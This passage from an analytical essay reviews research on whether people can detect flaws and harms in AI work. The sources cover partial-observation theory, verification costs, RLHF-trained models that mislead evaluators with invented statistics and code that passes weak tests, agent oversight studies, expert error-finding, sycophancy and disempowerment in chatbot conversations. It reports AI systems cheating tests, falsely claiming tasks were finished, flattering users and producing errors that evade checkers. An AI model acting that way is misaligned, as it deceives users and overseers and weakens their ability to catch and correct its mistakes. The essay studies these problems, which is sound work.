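Their theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what the judge sees. If training produces a system that looks best but is not, and the system that is truly best does not look best, then the trained system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because apparent value equals true value plus the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Compared with the truly best system, the trained system has a lower true value and a higher apparent one, so its overestimation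 error must be higher or its underestimation error lower. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone.

Developers could train AI systems better if they knew exactly what judges see and believe. In four small tests where standard training failed, Lang and colleagues built that knowledge into the training, and the system learned the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the user whether or not the assistant would have hidden errors, so the system could not have learned from any amount of feedback how much she would mind hidden errors.

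Like the judgments in these examples, complaints are feedback from people who see only part of what happened, although the judges are not quite the same as people who contest decisions. If a developer trains a system to reduce complaints, the system may learn to do less harm, or to do it where people will not notice. The three rounds in the first example removed about 612 detectable errors. If one in ten of those had become hidden instead of disappearing, there would be about 361 hidden errors instead of 300. Contestation would then have increased the number of hidden errors as well as their share. The theorem gives no estimate of how often this would happen.

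### Cases that look the same

More careful judgement cannot always help. If a person cannot tell two cases apart, any conclusion she draws from what she perceives must be the same for both. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states this as a lemma. In symbols, if P(x) is what she perceives in case x, her verdict is some function g(P(x)), so if P(x) = P(y), then g(P(x)) = g(P(y)).

If the woman whose AI-drafted will left out the clause covering the rest of her estate cannot tell a complete will from an incomplete one, she has to accept both or reject both. Urging her to be vigilant may change how she judges the wills, but it does not help her tell them apart. She could distrust every AI-drafted will, but then she would reject the good ones too.

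Mahran extends this to several observers who pool what they perceive. The group fails to distinguish two cases only if every member does. A single lawyer among the users can therefore make an error detectable when a million more people without legal training would not. The lemma applies to each observer's view of a case, so it does not rule out finding an error in the records of a whole population.

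The lemma has limits. Perception here includes any tools a person uses, so a checklist might be enough to tell the two wills apart. A person can also tell two cases apart without knowing which is better. The student with the AI tutor could easily distinguish a fluent summary from an unusual argument, but preferred the wrong one. And the lemma does not imply that capable systems will produce more cases that people cannot tell apart.

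### What people can afford to check

A flaw may also stay hidden because looking for it costs too much. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models each task as having a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power grows. The cost to verify is w × t ÷ S, where w is an expert's wage, t is how long it takes to find out whether the result is good, and S is how much experience the expert has. The time t is a few milliseconds for a programming error that stops code from compiling, but years for a venture capital investment.

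A firm automates a task when that costs less than paying a person to do it, and it can afford to verify the result when checking costs no more than its budget allows. The verifiable share is the fraction of all tasks that meet both conditions. As computing power grows, the fraction of tasks worth automating approaches 100 per cent, but the verifiable share cannot exceed the fraction that people can afford to check.

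Suppose people have the resources to check 50 of every 100 tasks. Firms start with tasks that are easy to check, as they did with chat and short pieces of code, and automate 40, of which people can check 35. Later they automate all 100. Verified AI work has grown from 35 tasks to 50, but unverified AI work has grown from 5 to 50, or from an eighth of what AI does to half.

This conclusion depends largely on the assumption that computing power can grow without limit but human experience cannot. Catalini and colleagues think people's capacity to check AI's work may even shrink, because automation removes the routine work in which they learn to check, but that better training and monitoring tools could increase it. Much of the unverified work may also be correct, and people will notice some of the mistakes even though nobody paid for a check. The model therefore gives stronger support to the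 claim that institutions will check a smaller proportion of AI's work than to the claim that affected people will miss a larger proportion of its errors.

### Why errors in AI research may be harder to catch

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines the plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Some of this research consists of crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, where experts agree on what counts as success. Much of it consists of fuzzy tasks, where the criteria for success are unclear and competent judges may disagree. People are still good at some fuzzy tasks, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically flawed, such as when deciding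 what a set of experiments implies about how a future AI system will behave.

Human researchers also make mistakes on such tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to catch, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

- Optimisation pressure. Training favours work that human judges approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones judges miss.
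- Alien mistakes. Agents go wrong in ways that people do not, and reviewers may not think to look. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model that takes it.
- Correlated work. Agents that share training data and weights tend to be wrong together. If ten papers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one shared assumption that has a 20 per cent chance of being false, it is at least one in five.
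- Volume. Agents produce more research than people can read with care. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that a better generator can turn out many more plausible papers at little extra cost, while somebody has to verify each paper separately.
- Arguments that people cannot evaluate. A sound method for controlling a very capable system might depend on concepts that no human can follow, and so might an unsound one.

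These reasons differ in strength. The first is close to what Lang and colleagues proved for judges who see only part of what happened. The second may weaken as reviewers learn how AI systems go wrong. The last would reduce the detection probability to zero, but it concerns systems that do not yet exist.

Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks as evidence that current models already make such errors. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Developers could count these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that models misreport their work than that people cannot tell when they do.

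In most fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", and physicists abandoned the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot count on this, because the first sign of an error might be the harm a dangerous system does after its release. Most uses of AI are less extreme, but they differ a lot in how long it takes to discover an error.

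### Do better systems make up for it by erring less?

A defender of AI could argue that a system that rarely makes errors does little harm, however many of those errors are hidden. The strength of this argument depends largely on how quickly errors become rarer compared with how quickly they become harder to spot.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether stronger models' errors are harder to catch, using AI models as the checkers. Fifteen models judged one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without access to the right answers. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematical answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems on which every model had given some wrong answers, so the gap was not simply due to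 the stronger model failing only on harder problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong ones tended to make a mistake early and then reason from it consistently, so the whole solution looked sound.

The checker therefore missed 32 per cent of the weak model's errors and 83 per cent of the strong model's. At those rates, the strong model leaves fewer undetected errors only if it makes fewer than about 39 errors for every 100 the weak model makes. A large advance in capability might well reduce errors that much. In another of the experiments, GPT-4o filtered the answers of a smaller and a larger model to fairly easy mathematics problems. Filtering cut the larger model's lead in success rate from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, so it helped the smaller model more, but the larger one was still ahead. All these models are far less capable than those of late 2026, and people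 may miss different errors from the ones that AI checkers miss.

The reply is right that hidden harm need not grow, but it may not shrink either, because people tend to give better systems more work and more important work. If the system that made 160 hidden errors handled twice as many cases, it would make 320, more than the 300 made by the system it replaced, even if the errors were no more severe. The threshold of 1.875 therefore applies to the increase in severity multiplied by the increase in volume.

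The reply also doesn't make the absence of complaints good evidence. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that a system has a serious flaw, and a 90 per cent chance that affected people would notice such a flaw and complain. If nobody complains, the chance of a flaw falls to 9 per cent. Now take a better system, with only a 10 per cent chance of a flaw, but where people would notice the flaw and complain just 20 per cent of the time. If nobody complains, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. You can trust the two systems about equally, but in the second case nearly all of that trust has to come from something other than the lack of complaints.

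### Is checking easier than producing?

The other reply is that people do not need to be as capable as an AI system to judge its work. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike calls this the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. People miss many bugs in a large program, but if a second AI model points to a possible bug, checking whether it is real is much easier than finding it would have been. John Wentworth disagrees, and suggests in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that differing beliefs about how easy verification is explain much of the difference between his views on AI and those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher.

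Checking an output should generally be easier than producing it, because producing something good means searching through a vast number of possibilities, while judging it means looking at one (*Rubric Curriculum RL*, 2026). But the paper notes that where no exact check exists, the judgement is only approximate. Choosing outputs by it then improves their average quality without guaranteeing that any of them is correct.

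Tasks also vary greatly in how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples from across the range. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and seconds to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but learning whether it is good for people would take years. Preparation can make a task easier to check, as when someone writes an answer key or a good set of tests for a program.

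People often support the principle that checking work is easier than doing it with an analogy from computer science, where most experts believe that some problems are far harder to solve than to check. These problems belong to a class called NP, which is defined as containing only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the analogy assumes much of what it is meant to prove. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. A customer can avoid this problem by rejecting any program that does not obviously stop and asking for a simpler one, which works well if she can tell a program that is obviously fine from one that only looks fine.

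Experiments with AI models give the principle some support. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three versions of it: recognising a fact may be easier than recalling it, checking a calculation easier than doing it, and appreciating good writing easier than producing it. They tested the first by training eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. But when they were retrained on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer when asked and still confirmed the old one too, so a model like this used as a checker would approve outdated advice.

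*Hard2Verify* (2025) studied the second version with very hard mathematics problems. Three models each wrote solutions and then judged their own steps. They consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so the result shows only that the models rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

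Even if checking is always easier than producing, it may still be too hard for the people affected, given the time and knowledge they have. A task might take an expert a thousand hours to do and a hundred to check, but no patient or pensioner will spend a hundred hours checking it. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, accepts that some tasks allow a limited check that takes little effort. It holds that for others, such as deciding whether a mathematical model suits a problem, judging the work takes nearly as much competence as doing it. It adds that a plausible error can be harder to catch than to avoid.

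Leike's example also depends on somebody having pointed out the bug. Confirming one alleged error is much easier than confirming that a program has none, and affected people who don't suspect an error have no specific claim to check.

Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because training needs a fast and reliable signal of success. If so, AI systems will improve fastest on work that people or programs can check, and a growing share of their remaining errors may be in work that nobody can check easily.

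## How well do people find flaws in technical work done by AI?

In several experiments, people checking technical work missed about half of the errors, even though they knew they were looking for them. Technical work should be well suited to human checking, because a program's output is either right or wrong and most physics problems have one right answer, so checkers have a definite standard to compare the AI's work with.

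The implications for contestation depend on why reviewers missed the errors. A reviewer may overlook an error that she would have caught with another hour, or she may lack the knowledge or tools to recognise an error however long she looks. The argument about imperceptible harm mainly concerns errors that people cannot recognise, though an overlooked error can have the same result if nobody affected by it ever has time to check the work.

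### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model better at a task or only makes it seem better. The researchers trained small models on two tasks and compared human judgements of the work each model produced before and after training.

In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, all experienced readers, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own inputs. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

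| Task | Source of the training signal | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | People's judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering | Chatbot users' general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests per program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models at either task, but evaluators approved more of their work. When models were trained on the signal in the first row, evaluators misjudged 58.5 per cent of all answers, which is worse than chance. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but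 the model had made up the statistics.

The wrong programs got past the evaluators in a different way. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest of the roughly 34 tests supplied with each problem. The model learned to write programs that could handle simple inputs but fail on harder ones. Some of its wrong programs passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen, while wrong programs from before the training usually failed the first test. The new programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled loops, so evaluators relied on their tests even more.

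A reward based on two easy tests strongly encourages this, and a developer with a full set of tests would have no reason to use it. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often. The programming result is therefore mostly a warning about work that has no full set of tests. The question-answering result is harder to dismiss because one of its training signals came from ordinary users' preferences, which developers do train on.

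The experiment measured errors that people could find but the evaluators overlooked, since other people had already established the right answers with no time limit. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they were not simply trying less hard, but nobody tested whether they would have found more errors with several hours.

Adding evaluators might help less than expected. If a faulty program handles every simple input correctly, the fifth person to check it will probably write the same kind of test as the first and miss the same error.

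### Checking an agent's work afterwards

The models in that experiment are tiny by current standards, and they only produced answers for people to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and logs its steps with screenshots. They ran three studies with twelve participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

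In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. In six of them, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it".

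In the second study, people judged finished tasks using summaries that the researchers had made by hand. Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong results as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

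For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the log and compared this display with the plain log. Participants judged four results with each display, two of them wrong, and had about five minutes per result. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent. However, the averages in the paper imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each display. The whole improvement came from two correct results that participants rejected with the plain log. The new display helped participants find errors faster, but when they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the plain log.

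Participants in the last study could also have found most of the errors they missed, because they could open the websites and do the task themselves. But more time would not have revealed every error. One participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. In the aquarium task, the agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, and only two participants noticed. Someone who doesn't know that there is a price for residents has no reason to question a total that leaves it out.

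### What experts catch

Expertise helps less than one might hope when people check assessments rather than facts. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked twelve people with teaching experience to score twelve teaching videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

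The experts caught the 26 planted errors 44 per cent of the time and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29 per cent of the two-point errors and 55 per cent of the four-point ones. The researchers had discarded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video, so the experts had the information they needed to spot the rest. The misses were therefore mostly failures of attention, though some may have been honest disagreements, since teaching quality is hard to judge precisely and the experts' own scores had agreed only moderately before they saw the AI's.

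Missing a planted error also did limited harm in this study. The experts had already scored each video themselves, and they changed only 21 per cent of their scores after seeing a planted error. People affected by an AI system's work seldom have their own answer to rely on instead.

One of the study's videos contained a real error of a different kind. It explained meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and placed DNA copying in an early phase of the division. Cells actually copy their DNA before the division begins. All twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, while the AI judge flagged the mistake. One expert commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge the explanation. Rewatching the video might not have helped that expert, but a biology teacher might have caught the error the first time.

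In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected AI-written work with known errors in several fields and measured how well experts who had not recorded those errors found them. An AI model compared each expert's explanation with the recorded one to decide whether the expert had named the right error.

| Work | Who checked it | Flawed items flagged | Right error named |
|---|---|---|---|
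| Short computer programs | One programmer | 98% | Not measured |
| Sentences about surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 90% | 85% |
| Sentences about the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language | One expert | 87% | 87% |
| Sentences about American law | One lawyer | 82% | 59% |
| Answers to medical exam questions | One clinician | 44% | 34% |

The programmers' 98 per cent looks very different from the results of Wen and colleagues, although both groups judged short programs. Recchia and colleagues had kept only bugs that GPT-4 failed to find, so the bugs were not obvious. But nobody had trained a model to make these programs pass human checks, and the programmers had to supply an input that would make a faulty program fail. So how easily people find an error seems to depend a good deal on how the error came about.

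The programmers did much worse at checking explanations of the programs. Some explanations reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, such as correctly stating that a program had a bug but describing the wrong one. In most of these cases, only one of the two programmers noticed any flaw. People may read an argument less critically once they agree with its conclusion.

The medical answers come closest to testing what people can recognise. Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose hard American exam questions, 80 per cent of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly. Other clinicians, who helped to build the collection, could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. Each agreed with the official answer only 51 to 59 per cent of the time, with five options to choose from. Lack of time is unlikely to explain this, but many of these clinicians practised in Britain,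 and some of the supposed errors may reflect differences between British and American practice. The researchers set aside 97 of the 319 questions because neither clinician had picked the official answer.

Most of these medical errors could be recognised. When Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested newer AI models for the published version of *FindTheFlaws*, the best one correctly identified the error in 80 per cent of the flawed answers.

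Studies like these probably make people look better at finding errors than they are. To count the errors that people miss, researchers must know where the errors are, which normally means that somebody planted them or found them earlier. The count therefore leaves out errors that no expert can recognise. For the sentences about surgery, Recchia and colleagues counted a sentence as flawed only if both of their reviewers had faulted it. This gave them 598 flawed sentences and left out another 479 that only one reviewer had faulted. Some of the 479 were presumably false alarms, but others may have been real errors that one of the two doctors missed.

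### When the human answer is the wrong one

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer that an expert had worked out. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly, but Chandra and colleagues initially marked several of those 49 wrong. When they went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

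The experts had overlooked these errors, but could recognise them once they had a reason to look again, which was that Astra's answers differed from theirs. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, their answers would have matched and the mistake would have stayed in the answer key.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. Physicists re-examined AI models' answers to six widely used sets of physics problems. On three sets drawn from existing exercises and exams, they reviewed 152 answers that had originally been marked wrong and attributed only four of these cases to the AI. Many of the rest came from crude marking software, which in one case treated P/(3√6) and √6P/18 as different, although they are equal. People had also made many mistakes. In a set written by specialists in condensed matter physics,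 the reviewers repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one.

That audit was partly one-sided because, on four of the six sets, the reviewers looked only at questions where every attempt by one leading model had been marked wrong. They could not find wrong answers that had been marked correct on those sets. They could also see the AI's answers, and a convincing wrong answer might have persuaded some of them. Still, the audit is good evidence that a disagreement between a capable AI system and an expert no longer shows which of them is wrong.

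This matters for contestation because an objection is also a human judgement. Suppose an expert gets 10 per cent of a set of problems wrong and an AI system gets 2 per cent wrong, and that their mistakes are independent and they never give the same wrong answer. In 1,000 problems they will disagree 118 times. The expert alone will be wrong in 98 cases, the AI alone in 18, and both in 2. A developer who always corrected the system towards the expert's answer would make it worse far more often than better.

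The calculation applies best where both sides work from the same information, as in a physics problem. A woman contesting a benefits refusal may be much worse than the model at statistics, but she knows things about her illness that are not in her file.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Machine-checked proof is the strongest example of work that people can rely on without being able to judge it themselves. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem, its definitions and every step of its proof as code for a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean. A small part of that program, the kernel, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps and a short list of axioms. The result does not depend on how long the proof is, who wrote it, how convincing it looks or whether anyone understands it.

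AI systems now produce formal proofs for very hard problems. Chandra and colleagues mention two that AI agents have solved with such proofs: the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, and the "dying percolation conjecture", about random networks at the point where an infinite connected cluster is about to form. A mathematician can trust that the steps of a formal proof are valid without following any of them, so an error in the reasoning is very unlikely to go undetected.

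People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. The twin prime conjecture, for instance, is that for every number n there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If someone leaves out "larger than n" when writing it in code, the statement becomes trivial, because p = 3 works for every n. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader might think the conjecture had been proved.

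Other mistakes are less visible. If a theorem's assumptions contradict one another, anything follows from them, and the proof will be valid but worthless. A formula copied from a textbook may also change meaning in Lean, which defines 2 − 3 as 0 for whole numbers from zero upwards.

An expert who takes the time can usually recognise mistakes of this kind. The statement and its definitions tend to be far shorter than the proof, and they mostly use ideas she already knows. She can also test a definition by proving simple facts that should follow from it. Recognising these mistakes would become harder if AI systems began to state their results using concepts they had invented, because she would first have to work out what the concepts meant.

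The same method can prove that a computer program meets a written specification, but here too the proof's value depends mostly on the specification. In the programming task that Wen and colleagues set, a program could have been wrong even with a valid proof that it passed two simple tests. The welfare agency could likewise prove that its software refuses exactly those applicants whose predicted probability of refusal is above the threshold. The woman with relapsing multiple sclerosis would still get her letter, because the fault lies in what the agency chose to predict.

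## Can people tell when AI advice or strategy works against them?

People who follow advice see what happens next, but not what would have happened if they had ignored it. This makes bad advice harder to recognise than a faulty program, which a programmer can run again with different inputs. Advice can also change the opinions and habits people would use to judge it.

In experiments, most people did not notice that a biased AI system was influencing them, and people rated flattering advice higher than franker advice. Some people recognise bad advice after acting on it, but often too late to undo what they did.

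### Opinions that writers took for their own

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. People with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. Their answers to a survey about social media afterwards also moved towards the assistant's view, which suggests they were not only accepting its suggestions to save effort.

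*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware that the suggestions were biased. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. A person can believe that an assistant is biased and still think she reached her opinion independently.

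This influence was unnoticed but not imperceptible. The suggestions were on the screen, and a writer could have started a sentence for the other side to see how the assistant continued it, though she would have needed a reason to try. The surveys came soon after the writing, so the shifts in opinion may have faded later, and a slightly different opinion about the death penalty does not make anyone materially worse off. The effect could matter more if millions of people used the same assistant and it shifted all their opinions in the same direction.

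### Advice that flatters

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how common it is. They gave eleven models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had voted that the writer of every post was in the wrong, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

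Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of the model's answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

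The experiment measured what people intended to do and did not check whether they later apologised. Part of the gap may have come from the other model, which could have made people more apologetic than they would have been without advice. But both groups judged advice about their own lives, and they preferred the kind that made them less willing to make peace.

The person worst affected may never have seen the conversation. Suppose a man quarrels with his sister, and a chatbot assures him that he owes her nothing. She notices that he has not apologised, but she has no way of knowing that a chatbot advised him, so she blames only him. He is happy with the advice, so neither of them gives the developer a reason to change how the chatbot responds.

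Developers can look for sycophancy without waiting for complaints. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found it in 9 per cent of conversations where people asked Claude for guidance and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. The company trained a later model, Opus 4.7, on invented conversations that resembled the cases where Claude had been most sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often as the previous version.

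### Effects that only a comparison reveals

Most people act on the advice they get from AI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute with 2,302 people, a representative sample of the British public. Of those who talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, 75 per cent later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the figure was still 60 per cent when the problem was severe and the stakes of the recommendation were high.

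The advice had no significant lasting effect on well-being compared with a casual conversation. This isn't evidence of harm, though the advice may have helped some people and hurt others, which an average wouldn't show. But no participant could have discovered the result from her own experience. If she felt better two weeks later, she couldn't tell whether she would have felt just as good after a casual conversation. The researchers found the result by comparing people who had been randomly assigned to different conversations.

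Software developers misjudged a much simpler effect, whether AI saved them time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) of the research group METR, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. A random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI.

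In February 2026, METR reported on a second round with newer tools. AI appeared to cut task time by about 18 per cent for developers who had taken part in the first study and by 4 per cent for new recruits, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. The slowdown in the first study is therefore probably out of date. The developers' mistake about it is still informative because, even with better tools, a developer does each task only once and so can't compare how long it takes with and without AI.

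### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Experiments show what can happen, but they do not show how often it happens in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on its consumer website, Claude.ai, during one week in December 2025. They were looking for signs of disempowerment, which is a loss of people's ability to see their situation accurately, act on their own values or influence the institutions that govern them. A single conversation reveals little about institutions, so they concentrated on the individual and measured three kinds of distortion:

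- Reality distortion leaves a person with false beliefs. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or intelligence agencies were spying on them.
- Value judgement distortion happens when a person hands her moral judgements over to the AI system. Some users repeatedly asked whether a partner was manipulative and accepted Claude's verdict.
- Action distortion happens when a person lets the AI system make decisions that ought to express her own values. Some users had Claude write their messages to a romantic interest and sent them word for word.

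To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations and researchers saw only summaries. One model removed conversations that had little relevance to the question, such as requests for help with code. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. The table combines figures from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it.

| Kind of distortion | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
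|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe potential for each kind of distortion appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The risk was concentrated in certain subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

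### Potential harm and later regret

The middle columns of the table count conversations that could lead to disempowerment, whether or not they did. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's position. A patient depends on her doctor for prescriptions and for much of what she knows about her illness, so the doctor could disempower her, although a good doctor does not.

The last column covers conversations with signs that the potential harm had become real. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They had recognised the harm and traced it to the system, but only after sending the message. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret, although some had ended relationships or lost money because of those beliefs.

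The count of actual harm is probably too low, because most people who regret taking advice do not go back to the same conversation to say so. The counts of potential harm could be too high or too low. The first model missed about 12 per cent of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe, and the second model had only the user's side. If a woman writes that her husband takes her wages and Claude calls him abusive, Claude may well be right, but nobody can confirm that from the transcript. When a person rated 50 conversations as a check, the model gave exactly the same rating in 74 per cent of them and came within one level in 96 per cent.

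The study also covers only one company's assistant and treats each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether users gradually stopped making their own decisions over months.

### Approval of conversations that may do harm

Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 Claude.ai conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Overall, 79.8 per cent had a thumbs up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, for all three kinds of distortion. The pattern was similar within each subject, so it does not simply reflect people rating personal conversations more kindly than failed attempts at coding.

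Approval was also above the baseline when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the conversation, but well below it when there were signs that they had acted against their own values or adopted moral judgements that were not their own.

That drop is less informative than it looks, because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify actions that went against a user's values, so they had partly selected people who were unhappy. For value judgements, they found no clear examples on which to test their method, so that figure deserves little weight. The result for false beliefs is stronger evidence, because users did not need to express regret to be counted. This result is also what we would expect if people cannot see this kind of harm, since a man who falsely believes that his colleagues are conspiring against him will be grateful to the assistant that helped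 convince him.

High approval would be more worrying if developers' training methods rewarded these conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented conversations in which a user invited a disempowering answer. They generated 32 replies to each and selected among them using a preference model, the kind of model used in place of human judges during training. This hardly changed the share of disempowering replies, which suggests that standard training neither strongly encourages such replies nor removes them.

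The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the period, and Sharma and colleagues could not say why. One possible explanation they give is that, as models make fewer basic mistakes, people may send fewer ratings about those mistakes. Personal conversations would then make up a larger share of the rated conversations, even if the advice had not become worse.

### Moves whose cost comes later

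Strategic advice is even harder to judge, because a bad move can look good for a long time. Chess is useful for studying this because a computer can find a player's mistakes after the game.

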